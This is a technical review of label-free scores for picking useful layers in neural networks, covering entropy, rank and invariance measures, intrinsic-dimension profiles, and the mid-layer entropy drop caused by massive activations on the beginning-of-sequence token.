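The number of rows also limits the score. A text with 10 tokens has a prompt entropy of at most $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, and one with 100 tokens can reach 4.61. To compare texts of different lengths, researchers usually divide each score by its maximum. For dataset entropy, the limit is the logarithm of the number of texts or of the vector width, whichever is smaller, so layers should be compared on the same texts.

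### Linear spread and intrinsic dimension

Like PCA, all these scores count straight directions, so a winding curve with an ID of 1 can have a high effective rank. Consider the closed curve

$$x(t) = (\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t, \ldots, \cos 25t, \sin 25t)$$

with $t$ running evenly around the circle. The 50 coordinates all vary equally and are uncorrelated with each other, so the effective rank and the participation ratio are both 50 and the anisotropy is 0.02.

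Effective rank can also be much lower than ID. A solid 50-dimensional ball, centred at the origin and stretched a thousandfold in one direction, still has an ID of 50, but its anisotropy is almost 1 and its effective rank is only about 1.5. In *What Makes a Good Layer?*, a study of music models, Kanatas, Kong and colleagues (2026) note that ID does not show how the variance is distributed over the dimensions.

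A layer can therefore be "high-dimensional" by one measure and "compressed" by the other. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) link the two measures to separate hypotheses about why middle layers are useful. They use RankMe as a sign of rich and varied meaning, and ID as a sign of the capacity to hold information.

### Scores that use altered copies

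A layer's vectors may spread widely because of differences that don't matter, such as typing errors in text or background noise in a recording. Invariance scores are meant to discount such variation. The user randomly alters each input, usually to make two or more copies, and checks whether the vectors for copies of the same input stay close together compared with the vectors for copies of other inputs.

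**InfoNCE** treats this as a matching game. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the vectors of two altered copies of input $i$, let $s$ be a similarity such as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and let $\tau$ be a positive constant called the temperature. The loss is

$$\text{InfoNCE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{\exp(s(a_i,b_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s(a_i,b_j)/\tau)}$$

The loss is low when each $a_i$ is much closer to its own partner than to the other $N-1$ candidates. If all the vectors are identical, the loss is $\ln N$. Because the loss depends on $N$ and $\tau$, values from set-ups that differ in either are not comparable.

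**LiDAR**, short for Linear Discriminant Analysis Rank, is the score that Thilak and colleagues proposed as an improvement on RankMe. It treats each input as a class of its own, with the altered copies as members. One matrix, $\Sigma_b$, is the covariance of the class means, and another, $\Sigma_w$, is the average covariance of the copies around their class mean, plus a small constant on the diagonal. The score is the exponential of the entropy of the normalised eigenvalues of

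$$\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2}$$

If both matrices are diagonal, each eigenvalue is the variance between inputs divided by the variance between copies in one direction. Suppose the variance between inputs is 4 in each of three directions, while the variance between copies is 0.1 in two of them and 40 in the third. The ratios are 40, 40 and 0.1, and the LiDAR score is 2.02. The third direction adds almost nothing to the score, even though it has the largest total variance.

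LiDAR counts directions but does not measure how well they separate the inputs. Ratios of 40, 40 and 40 give a score of 3, and so do ratios of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, even though the copies of different inputs overlap heavily in the second case. Skean and colleagues are therefore only partly right to describe the score as a check of how tightly the copies cluster.

**DiME** is a difference of matrix-based entropies, which Skean, Hoyos Osorio and colleagues (2023), in *DiME*, designed to behave like mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Let $K_A$ be the Gram matrix of the first copies and $K_B$ that of the second copies. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry, written $K_A \circ K_B$, keeps a pair of inputs similar only if they are similar in both sets of copies. DiME compares the entropy of this product with its average after randomly shuffling the inputs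 in $K_B$:

$$\text{DiME} = \mathbb{E}_\Pi\big[S(K_A \circ \Pi K_B \Pi^\top)\big] - S(K_A \circ K_B)$$

Here $\Pi$ is a random reordering and $S$ is the entropy of a matrix's normalised eigenvalues. The score is high when the two sets of copies share a pattern of similarities that shuffling destroys.

A small calculation shows that the three scores measure different things. It uses four inputs. All altered copies of the same input have the same vector, so the layer is perfectly invariant. The table uses $\alpha = 1$, unit vectors, and the low-temperature limit of InfoNCE.

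| Layer | Dataset entropy | InfoNCE (lower is better) | LiDAR | DiME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four inputs have the same vector | 0 | 1.39 | undefined | 0 |
| Two perpendicular vectors, each shared by two inputs | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Four perpendicular vectors | 1.39 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

InfoNCE and LiDAR give their best scores when every input has its own direction. DiME is 0 in that case, because four equally unrelated inputs have no pattern of similarities for the shuffling to destroy. DiME is highest for the layer that groups the inputs, which may suit someone sorting texts by topic, if the groups match the topics.

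The choice of alterations matters at least as much as the choice of score. Skean and colleagues split words and replaced characters at random, which turned "The quick brown fox" into "The quDUk b rown fox". Their scores measure how well a layer handles badly garbled spelling, and are weak evidence of whether it gives paraphrases similar vectors. A layer that ignores typing errors would also be a poor choice for identifying authors by their typing habits. For LiDAR, Kanatas and colleagues made ten altered copies of each music clip by, for example, adding noise and shifting the pitch. They left out pitch shifts for tasks like recognising the key, where those shifts change the answer, and left out time stretching for rhythm tasks. This is sensible, but it means that the scores relied on some knowledge of the task, though no labels.

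### Does matrix-based entropy unify these metrics?

Skean and colleagues argue that compression, geometry and invariance are all aspects of how the Gram matrix distributes variance, and that matrix-based entropy gives a single view of all three. They support the claim with three theorems.

The claim is mostly sound for the scores based on one spectrum, because matrix-based entropy, participation ratio and anisotropy are all computed from the same shares $q_i$, and effective rank is computed from the same singular values.

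Curvature, the average angle by which the path of token vectors turns, can be computed from the full Gram matrix but not from its eigenvalues alone. If four tokens lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, the path never turns when it visits them in that order, but in the order 0, 2, 1, 3 it reverses direction at both inner points. Reordering the rows of $Z$ leaves the singular values unchanged, so the prompt entropy is the same for both orders.

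Invariance is also a separate property, because the spectrum of the original vectors doesn't show where the altered copies would lie. Even with perfect invariance, DiME in the table rises and then falls as dataset entropy increases.

Theorem 1 of Skean and colleagues states that the effective rank of $Z$ is at most $\exp(S_1)$, so that a large effective rank implies a high entropy. The matrix with singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1 is a counterexample, with an effective rank of 3.46 and an $\exp(S_1)$ of 2.31. In their proof, they scale both the singular values and the eigenvalues to add up to 1, then treat each eigenvalue as the square of the matching singular value. These conditions can't all hold if more than one singular value is nonzero, because the squares of several positive numbers that add up to 1 add up to less than 1.

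With the definition of Roy and Vetterli, which the theorem cites, the inequality runs the other way:

$$\exp(S_1) \le \text{effective rank}$$

Squaring the singular values shifts share from weaker directions to stronger ones, which makes the distribution less even and lowers its entropy. Effective rank and $\exp(S_1)$ are equal only if all the nonzero singular values are equal. So a high matrix-based entropy guarantees a high effective rank, but a layer with an effective rank of 724 can have an $\exp(S_1)$ of 2.5, as in the earlier example.

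The theorem holds if "effective rank" means that of the Gram or covariance matrix instead of $Z$. The singular values of those matrices are already the squares of $Z$'s singular values, so the effective rank is exactly $\exp(S_1)$. Skean and colleagues describe prompt entropy as the effective rank of the token covariance matrix in the slides for a conference talk on the paper. But with that definition, the theorem reduces to a quantity equalling itself, and it doesn't apply to RankMe.

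**Theorem 2** links prompt entropy to dataset entropy. With $N$ texts and vectors of width $D$, dataset entropy should be about $\ln(D^2/N)$ if every text has maximal prompt entropy, and about $\ln(D^2/N^3)$ if every text has minimal prompt entropy. For 10,000 texts and a width of 1,024, the second formula gives −13.8, but dataset entropy can't be negative. The error occurs because the proof doesn't divide the eigenvalues by their total, as the definition requires, so it treats a change in the length of the mean vectors as a change in entropy.

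With the division restored, the difference disappears. The proof assumes that the mean vectors point in random directions in both cases, and for random directions the order-2 entropy is roughly

$$-\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}+\frac{1}{D}\right)$$

whatever the prompt entropy. This is close to $\ln N$ when there are far fewer texts than dimensions. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect layers with high prompt entropy to have high dataset entropy. Its assumptions are also far from real text, because the inputs are random Gaussian vectors and the network has to turn its output whenever someone rotates its input.

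**Theorem 3** states that

$$\ln N - \text{InfoNCE} \le I(X;Z) \le H(Z)$$

where $I(X;Z)$ is the mutual information between the input and its vector, and $H(Z)$ is an entropy. The proof uses ordinary Shannon entropy, for which the second inequality is standard when the vectors take a discrete set of values. Skean and colleagues then interpret $H(Z)$ as dataset entropy, although their appendix calls the two only "analogous". The distinction is an old one. *Information Theoretic Learning with Infinitely Divisible Kernels* (2013) introduces matrix-based entropy as a quantity that obeys similar axioms, and not as an estimate of Shannon entropy.

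The bound fails if dataset entropy replaces Shannon entropy. Suppose the vectors of 100 inputs are spaced evenly around a circle, and both altered copies of each input have the same vector as the original. At a low enough temperature, the InfoNCE loss is close to 0 because every copy can be matched to its pair, so the left side of the bound is close to $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. The dataset entropy is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, because the vectors vary equally in two dimensions. A layer can therefore be excellent at telling inputs apart and still have very low dataset entropy.

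### What follows for accuracy on a task

Even with these errors corrected, the theorems would not show that a layer with a better score gives a more accurate probe, because none of them involves labels. A layer could spread its vectors evenly over a thousand directions that have nothing to do with the task, and random noise in place of the features would have a very high effective rank.

Garrido and colleagues base their argument for RankMe on Cover's theorem, according to which a linear classifier fits its training data more easily when its inputs have a higher rank. But fitting the training data is rarely difficult when the vectors are wide. A probe on 160 examples with 4,096 numbers each can usually fit any labels, including random ones, so a good fit doesn't ensure the accuracy on new examples that the user wants. Garrido and colleagues treat a high rank as necessary but not sufficient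 for good performance, and advise using it only to compare training runs of the same method.

The theory does not settle whether a high or a low score is better. Wang and colleagues, following the argument from Cover's theorem, test picking the layer with the highest RankMe. The slides by Skean and colleagues recommend the layer with the lowest prompt entropy for autoregressive transformers, while their paper links higher dataset entropy to more robust features. However, when they compared the layers of Pythia 410M, MTEB scores had a negative rank correlation with dataset entropy, LiDAR and DiME, and a positive one with InfoNCE. Layers with more useful features thus tended to be less invariant by all three invariance scores (LiDAR, DiME and InfoNCE).

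## Is the useful layer where intrinsic dimension is high or where it is low?

In most trained networks, the estimated intrinsic dimension rises over the early layers and falls again later. Researchers have drawn two opposite rules from this pattern, although their results conflict less than the rules do. Those working on protein and image models favour the low region after the peak, while those working on language models favour the peak itself.

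### The rise and fall in image classifiers

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) measured ID profiles for 14 convolutional networks trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. They used TwoNN to estimate the ID at each layer separately for seven categories, with 500 photographs from each. In the VGG and ResNet networks, which made up 13 of the 14, the average ID rose to between 100 and 120 at 20 to 40% depth, then fell, usually to about ten at the output. The peak is unlikely to be an artifact of the small samples, which probably made it look lower than it was.

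An untrained copy of one network had a nearly flat ID profile. In a small network for handwritten digits, trained on randomly shuffled labels that it could only memorise, ID grew in the second half instead of falling. The fall therefore seems to depend on learning categories that carry over to new images. The fall doesn't help much with choosing a layer, because the best layer for the categories a classifier learned in training is normally at the end.

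The small digit network showed no early rise in ID when trained on ordinary images with correct labels. Ansuini and colleagues then brightened each image by a random amount, the same for every pixel, and the estimated ID of the input dropped from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on these images still classified about 98% of them correctly, but its ID now rose in the early layers. The random brightness stretches the cloud of images along one direction, so an image's nearest neighbours are mostly images of similar brightness, and the estimate misses much of the variation in the shapes of the digits. Once the early layers have removed the differences in brightness, the estimate picks up the other dimensions again and rises.

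*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) likewise argues that any set with one greatly stretched coordinate would have a measured ID of 1, whatever its true dimension. In the networks trained on the paper's synthetic data, ID fell steadily with depth.

### Can the dimension really rise?

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that the true ID cannot rise from one layer to the next when the map between them is Lipschitz, meaning that it never stretches the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor. Nearly all standard network layers are Lipschitz. In the brightness experiment, the estimate rose even though removing brightness can only have lowered the true dimension.

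In three language models, the rise in intrinsic dimension was traced to the distances between last-token vectors. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. Suppose a vector's two nearest neighbours are at distances 10 and 11 in one layer and 20 and 21 in a later one. The ratio of the larger distance to the smaller falls from 1.10 to 1.05, and the TwoNN estimate from this one vector rises from 10.5 to 20.5. If both distances had doubled, the estimate would not have changed.

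The matrix-based entropy of the vectors followed a curve much like the ID profile, so Schulte and Rügamer suggest reading these profiles as a sign of how evenly variance spreads over linear directions. That can't fully explain them, because Ansuini and colleagues found that the profile of a PCA count had the same shape in trained and untrained versions of VGG-16, while the TwoNN profiles differed greatly.

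The theorem also applies less directly to language models than to image classifiers. It concerns the whole output of a layer, while the features for a sentence are a single pooled vector. A last-token vector draws on the previous layer's vectors for all earlier tokens, so it can gain dimensions that those vectors already had. Schulte and Rügamer avoid this problem with a second argument. There are only finitely many token sequences of a given length, and a finite set of points has dimension zero, so the true ID is zero at every layer. That is correct, but it means the true ID can't be used to compare layers. An ID profile describes how neighbours are arranged at the distances typical of the sample, which may still help to find a good layer even if "dimension" is the wrong name for it.

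### Proteins and pixels: low ID after the first peak

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) studied two families of transformers trained without labels. The ESM-2 models learned to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences, and the image GPT (iGPT) models learned to predict an image pixel by pixel. The paper averaged the token vectors and used TwoNN to estimate intrinsic dimension.

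To see how useful each layer was, they checked whether inputs with the same label lay close together. Let $m_i$ be the number of input $i$'s $k$ nearest neighbours that share its label. With $N$ inputs, the score is

$$\chi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{m_i}{k}$$

It is 1 if all the neighbours share the input's label, and it involves no trained probe.

In ESM-2, the intrinsic dimension peaked within roughly the first third of the network, at about 20 in the 35-million-parameter model, 25 in the 650-million model and 32 in the 3-billion model. It then dropped to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half the layers, and rose again near the end. The final rise fits the training task, since the last layers have to restore individual amino acids.

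The labels came from a database of 10,256 proteins in 288 superfamilies. Members of a superfamily share an ancestor and a similar structure, but their sequences can be very different. Biologists call members with very different sequences remote homologs. Valeriani and colleagues left close relatives out of the score to make the test harder. With $k=10$, neighbour agreement started near zero, climbed throughout the peak in intrinsic dimension, levelled off at about 0.8 on the low-dimension plateau, and was down to 0.4 at the last hidden layer. In another protein model, ProtT5, searching for the single nearest relative was about 6% more accurate on a plateau layer than on the last hidden layer.

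The iGPT experiments used 90,000 ImageNet pictures from 300 classes. The ID peaked early, at a value of 25 to 32 depending on the model's size. In the two larger models it then dipped to about 22 at around 40% depth before a second, lower peak. The fraction of a picture's 30 nearest neighbors that shared its class was highest near that dip. It reached 0.15 in the small model, 0.27 in the medium one and 0.35 in the large one, compared with about 0.003 by chance.

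They therefore propose choosing a layer without labels by computing the ID profile, finding the first peak, and using the low-ID layer that follows it. The evidence for this rule comes mostly from the models it was based on. These models are also a weak test of the rule, because fixed depths would have worked too. The plateau in ESM-2 is so long that a layer at 50% depth would fall on it, and 40% depth would have worked for iGPT. The smallest iGPT has no second peak, and so no clear dip for the rule to find, yet its class agreement also peaked at about 40% depth.

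A preliminary test on the language model Llama-2 70B is more independent. The model's intrinsic-dimension profile had three peaks and two dips, and agreement on the sentiment of film-review sentences was highest at the first dip, at 30% depth. The rule predicts this, but the test covered only one model and one dataset.

### Language models: useful features appear during the peak

Cheng and colleagues used GRIDE on last-token vectors to measure ID in five 32-layer language models: OPT 6.7B, Llama3 8B, Pythia 6.9B, OLMo 7B and Mistral 7B. In four of the models, the high-ID phase began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second ID peak near the end, but it was as high as the first only in OLMo.

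Two controls suggest that the main peak reflects something the models have learned about language. First, ID fell on shuffled text, which largely removed the peak. Second, copies of Pythia saved during training, which its developers published, showed a profile that was low at first and became higher and more peaked as training went on.

Cheng and colleagues then trained probes on every layer. For five tasks about the properties of a sentence, they used a small neural network with one hidden layer of 200 units. Two of the tasks concern surface form:

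- how long the sentence is
- which of 1,000 listed words it contains

The other three require some grasp of grammar or meaning:

- whether someone has swapped two neighbouring words
- whether someone has swapped two clauses
- whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb

Accuracy on sentence length fell sharply from around the start of the peak. Accuracy on the three harder tasks generally reached its maximum within the peak and then stayed about the same, though in OLMo the maximum sometimes came later. The accuracy of linear probes for sentiment in film reviews and toxicity in online comments also levelled off within the peak and stayed high afterwards. When the probes for the five sentence tasks were trained on shuffled labels as a check, accuracy stayed at chance.

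OPT provides the best evidence that the link is more than a coincidence of depth. Its peak starts about ten layers later than in the other models, and its accuracy on the harder tasks also levels off later.

They also found each text's nearest neighbour at one layer and checked how that neighbour ranked by closeness at another. Nearest neighbours at the peak tended to rank poorly at the first layer, so the models had regrouped the texts by the peak. Texts also had similar neighbours at different models' peaks, which suggests that the models come to arrange the texts similarly.

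The claim that accuracy converges "within the ID peak" is imprecise, because the peak phase covers over 40% of the layers in most of the models. The phase also includes part of the descent, since Cheng and colleagues end it at the inflection point after the maximum, where the curve starts to level off. They also trained every linear probe with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, which may make early layers look worse than they are. Schulte and Rügamer found that vectors get longer with depth, so the probes on early layers may have learned more slowly unless the vectors were first rescaled.

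These results show roughly where useful features begin, but they do not identify a best layer, because accuracy stays high after the peak. Someone classifying film reviews could use a layer well past the peak and get about the same accuracy as at the peak itself.

### How far the two findings conflict

Both groups found that features for abstract tasks were poor before the peak in intrinsic dimension (ID) and good after it. In ESM-2, neighbour agreement was still rising at the ID maximum, so that layer would have been a poor choice. In the language models, the low-ID layer after the first peak would have worked well for most tasks. On this evidence alone, a layer shortly after the first peak is a safer choice than the layer with the highest ID.

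Later studies complicate this advice, because they include tasks where the features get worse again after the peak.

Roschmann, Bouniot and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification*, used frozen image models to classify time series such as heart recordings. They cut each series into short segments, stacked the segments as rows of a grey image, and fed the image to the network. They mean-pooled the vectors of a layer and trained a logistic regression on the result. On average over 128 datasets, the best layer was 14 of 33 in a CLIP model, 12 of 28 in SigLIP 2 and 17 of 25 in DINOv3. In each model, this layer had the highest or second-highest intrinsic dimension (ID). The correlation between ID and accuracy across layers averaged 0.70. But two curves that both rise towards the middle layers and then fall will correlate anyway, so the correlation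 alone is weak evidence that ID adds anything to a rule such as "use the middle layer".

Work on brain recordings deals with that objection better. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, used language-model features to predict the brain activity of three people listening to about 20 hours of podcasts. Across the layers of four models, ID and prediction quality had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.96. The ID peak of Pythia 6.9B moved during training, which a fixed effect of depth could not cause, and settled at layer 13, where prediction quality also peaked. However, a PCA count correlated with prediction quality about as well as ID did, at 0.86 to 0.96, so the result may be about spread in general. Brain prediction got worse after the peak, while the sentiment probes did not.

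Which side of the peak is better can also depend on the label. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, gave several models 9,181 multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects and clustered the last-token vectors at each layer. In Llama3 8B, the ID peaked near layer 16. Clusters matched the subjects best in the early layers, before the peak. With five worked examples in the prompt, the match reached 0.82 at around layer 3 or 4, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clusters matched the answer letters A to D only after the peak, most clearly in a version of the model fine-tuned on such questions. At least for methods that rely on clustering, the better layers are therefore before the peak for sorting questions by subject and after it for predicting answers.

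Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, also found that answers emerge after the ID peak. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's own output matrix to its hidden layers, on every layer of 28 language models. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy typically jumped just after the peak. On arithmetic problems without answer options, accuracy in the larger Pythia models instead began to rise just after the ID reached a low. They caution that this evidence is correlational. The peak was also clear only in the output of each layer's feed-forward step. The ID changed more smoothly in the residual stream, the running total of layer outputs that most people use as frozen features.

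### Testing the explanations

The studies differ in several ways at once.

| Models and inputs | Pooling | Measure of usefulness | Most useful layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, proteins | mean | labels of neighbours | low plateau after the peak |
| iGPT, photographs | mean | labels of neighbours | near the dip after the first peak |
| Five language models, text | last token | trained probes | from the peak onward |
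| Three vision models, time series | mean | trained linear probe | at or next to the highest ID |
| OPT and Pythia, brain activity | last token | trained linear regression | near the peak |
| Llama3 8B, exam questions | last token | clusters | before the peak for subject, after it for answer |
| 28 language models, multiple choice | last token | the model's output matrix | just after the peak |

Cheng and colleagues suggest that pooling and the use of neighbours instead of trained probes may partly explain why their findings differ from those of Valeriani and colleagues.

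**Pooling** could matter because a last-token vector starts out with information about only one token. Attention then adds information from the rest of the text, which should raise both intrinsic dimension and accuracy, so the two might rise together only because the vector comes from the last token. With mean pooling, even the first layer's vector is an average of all the word vectors, which is often enough for a fair guess at the sentiment.

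Mean pooling alone can't make layers with low intrinsic dimension (ID) the best ones, because Roschmann and colleagues used it and found the best layers where ID was high. In a convolutional image network, Valeriani and colleagues found that averaging over image positions lowered the ID but left the shape of its profile across layers much the same. This doesn't establish whether the same holds for language models, where the alternative to averaging is to use the last token.

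**The measure of usefulness** fits the table better. Neighbour agreement counts all variation equally, so variation unrelated to the label can obscure the classes, whereas a trained probe can learn to ignore that variation. For example, 1,000 vectors might be split evenly between two classes, with one coordinate equal to −1 in the first class and +1 in the second, and $m$ further coordinates that vary randomly with variance 1, regardless of class. A linear probe can separate the classes perfectly for any moderate $m$. The squared distance between two vectors is larger by 4 if their classes differ, but the random coordinates add $2m$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8m}$.

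With $m=5$, the nearest neighbour almost always has the same class. With $m=100$, the random part has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 28, so the extra 4 is small relative to the random variation, and the nearest neighbour has the same class only about two-thirds of the time. Neighbour agreement therefore favours the layer with the lower ID, even though both layers are equally good for a probe.

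In the table, the three results that rely on neighbours or clusters place the most useful layers away from the peak, while the three that rely on trained probes or regression find useful features at the peak. The choice of measure may explain this difference, but none of these studies changed only the measure. Valeriani and colleagues point out that earlier work with linear probes also found good features in the intermediate layers of iGPT. "Intermediate" could mean the dip or a layer nearer the peak, so that result fits both explanations.

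**The training objective** is a weaker explanation. ESM-2 learned to fill in masked tokens, while the language models learned to predict the next token. But iGPT also learned to predict the next token, and its best layers were near the dip, as in ESM-2. The best layer of Llama-2 70B for sentiment was near the dip too. The objective probably does affect the end of the profile, where the ID of ESM-2 returns to about its input value.

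**The type of data** doesn't explain the conflict either. Llama-2 70B followed the low-ID rule even on ordinary text, while image models followed the high-ID rule on time series. The model's familiarity with the data may matter more. Time series drawn as grey images look very different from the pictures these models were trained on, and Odonnat and colleagues found that the best layer of a vision model is further from the end when the images are unfamiliar. The high-ID layers may do well on time series partly because they come before the layers that specialise in the original training task.

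The difference in measures is therefore the best-supported explanation for the conflict, though pooling may also contribute. The exam questions show that the best layer can also depend on the choice of label, which would be true even if everyone used the same measure.

### An experiment that would separate them

The easiest useful experiment would use existing models. A researcher could run Llama3 8B, ESM-2 650M and the large iGPT once each on labelled inputs and save both the mean and the last-token vector at every layer. For each type of vector, they would compute an ID profile with GRIDE at a single $k$. They would then score every layer on the same held-out inputs, once with nearest neighbours and once with logistic regression. They should give both methods the same labelled examples and standardise the vectors before training the regression.

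This gives four combinations of pooling and measure for each model. If the measure is the cause, switching from neighbours to a probe should move the oracle layer towards the ID peak under either pooling rule. If pooling is the cause, switching from the mean to the last token should have the same effect under both measures. If only one of the four combinations stands out, the two factors interact. Each model needs at least two kinds of label, such as an exam question's subject and its answer, because a single label could favour one side of the peak for reasons specific to that label.

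Separating the effects of the training objective and the type of data requires more models. A researcher could compare a gap-filling model such as BERT with an autoregressive text model of similar size and depth, then compare ESM-2 with an autoregressive protein model such as ProGen2. If changing the objective moves the oracle layer in the same way for text and proteins, the objective matters. If the oracle layer stays near the dip for proteins and near the peak for text under both objectives, the type of data matters.

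These comparisons would still show only that ID and usefulness are correlated. To test whether high ID itself hurts neighbour agreement, the researcher could take the vectors from the low region after the peak and add random coordinates until their estimated ID matches the peak's. The added coordinates remove no information about the label. If neighbour agreement falls to about its level at the peak while the probe's accuracy barely changes, extra variation alone could explain why neighbour agreement is higher in the low region.

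The analysis should treat each model-task pair as one observation, because neighbouring layers are too similar to count separately. It should also report how far three rules, set in advance, fall short of choosing the best layer: taking the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension, the layer with the lowest intrinsic dimension after the first peak, or a layer at a fixed depth.

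## Why does entropy fall in the middle of a language model, and does the fall mark good features?

Prompt entropy, the matrix-based entropy of one text's token vectors, drops sharply in the middle layers of many language models and rises again near the end. Researchers call this dip the compression valley. Much of the drop comes from one or a few tokens with enormous vectors, which carry little or no information about the text. Low entropy is therefore not necessarily a sign of good features, even though several studies found the best layers for classification at about the same depth.

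### The valley and the redundancy explanation

Skean and colleagues measured prompt entropy on Wikipedia text at every layer of three models. It fell steeply in the middle of Pythia 410M, stayed high throughout BERT, and changed little with depth in Mamba. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, entropy fell further in the larger ones. The drop also grew during training, while the earliest layers soon stopped changing.

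They interpret the valley as the model discarding redundant information. They suggest that BERT has less need to do this because it reads the whole text at once, whereas an autoregressive model removes details as it forms its prediction. On this view, the middle layers make good features because they retain the meaning of the text without the noise.

To test how redundancy affects the mid-layer drop in entropy, they replaced some tokens of a text with other tokens from the same text. More repetition lowered the entropy in the middle layers of Pythia 410M. Replacing tokens with random ones from the whole vocabulary mainly raised the entropy of the first few layers. The repetition result fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it, because a text with many repeated tokens has less varied vectors from the start, so its entropy could be lower even in a network that discards nothing.

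Another of their measurements points to a different cause. Each transformer layer adds the outputs of its attention and feed-forward (MLP) steps to the residual stream, the network's running total. These outputs were only mildly compressed. The large drop in entropy appeared after they were added, which suggests that the running total already contained something very large.

### One token with an enormous vector

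Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues identified the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which many tokenizers put at the start of every text, as a likely cause of the fall in entropy. In the early layers, a few entries of this token's vector become extremely large, which researchers call a massive activation. Across six models, the length of the BOS vector jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and entropy fell at the same layers. Layer-to-layer changes in vector length and entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. In two Pythia models, the long vector and the entropy valley appeared together after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps.

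The fall in entropy depends on how long the BOS vector is relative to the others. Gemma 7B starts with long vectors for all tokens and creates the imbalance by shrinking all but the BOS vector.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations arise and disappear. One or two early steps, usually feed-forward, add these extreme values to the running total. Later steps typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the affected entries, so the extreme values persist until one or a few late steps add similar values with the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 steps, the extreme values appear at step 14, and steps 70 and 72 cancel them. This explains why Skean and colleagues found strong compression in the running total but not in the output of individual steps.

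In an autoregressive model, the first token's vector can't depend on later tokens. If every text starts with the same BOS marker, the marker's vector at a given layer is identical for every text, so no probe could use it to tell two texts apart. Sun and colleagues describe massive activations as working like extra model parameters, since they stay nearly constant whatever the input.

### Why one long vector forces entropy down

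Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that a sufficiently long BOS vector must produce low entropy. Let $M$ be its squared length and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the other token vectors. Let $a$ measure how closely the other vectors line up with it, from 0 if they are all perpendicular to it to 1 if they are all parallel. (Formally, $a$ is the average squared cosine of the angle to the BOS vector, weighted by squared length.)

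The largest squared singular value, $\sigma_1^2$, is the largest sum of squared coordinates that the token vectors have along any single direction. The direction of the BOS vector is one candidate. Along it, the BOS token contributes $M$ and the other tokens contribute $aR$ in total. The best direction must do at least as well, so

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + aR$$

This is the theorem. The squared lengths of all the vectors add up to $M+R$, so the share of variation along the strongest direction, the anisotropy, is at least

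$$p = \frac{M+aR}{M+R}$$

When the top direction holds at least a share $p$, entropy is highest if it holds exactly $p$ and the other directions share the rest equally. With $r$ directions in use, this gives

$$S_1 \le -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)+(1-p)\ln(r-1)$$

The bound requires $p$ to be at least $1/r$, which is always true when one vector is much longer than the rest. As $p$ approaches 1, the bound approaches 0.

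Consider a text with 100 ordinary tokens whose vectors have length 1, and a BOS token whose vector has length 100 and is perpendicular to all of them. Then $M = 10{,}000$, $R = 100$ and $a = 0$, so the top direction holds $10{,}000/10{,}100$, or about 99%, of the variation. At most 101 directions are in use, and the bound on the entropy is

$$0.010 + 0.046 + 0.046 \approx 0.10 \text{ nats}$$

The maximum entropy for 101 tokens is $\ln 101 \approx 4.6$ nats. The entropy here will be close to zero regardless of what the ordinary tokens encode, if anything.

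In this example, the exact entropy is $0.056 + 0.0099\,S_{\text{rest}}$, where $S_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of the ordinary tokens alone. The BOS token therefore shrinks any difference in $S_{\text{rest}}$ between two layers about a hundredfold.

| Ordinary tokens | Entropy without BOS | Entropy with BOS |
|---|---|---|
| All have the same vector | 0 | 0.056 |
| All are perpendicular to each other | 4.61 | 0.101 |

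RankMe, which doesn't square the singular values, is less sensitive to the BOS token, but adding that token still lowers it from 100 to 20 for the perpendicular tokens.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the measured entropy of Pythia 410M nearly matched their bound in the compressed layers. The match confirms that the long vector dominates those layers, but it gives no information about the ordinary tokens. When $p$ is close to 1, the highest and lowest possible entropies are both near zero, so the measurement will be close to the bound whatever the ordinary tokens are like.

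The repetition experiment doesn't fully fit this explanation. If one token held nearly all the variation, repeating ordinary words should hardly change the entropy, yet Skean and colleagues found that it fell sharply. Either ordinary tokens keep a noticeable share of the variation in Pythia 410M, or the repetition changes which tokens have massive activations.

### Removing the massive activation

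To test the cause, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first feed-forward step's contribution to the BOS token in Llama3 8B and changed nothing else. The BOS vector then stayed within twice the length of the other tokens' vectors, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activation builds up in more than one stage. Removing one stage weakened the compression, and removing all of them eliminated it.

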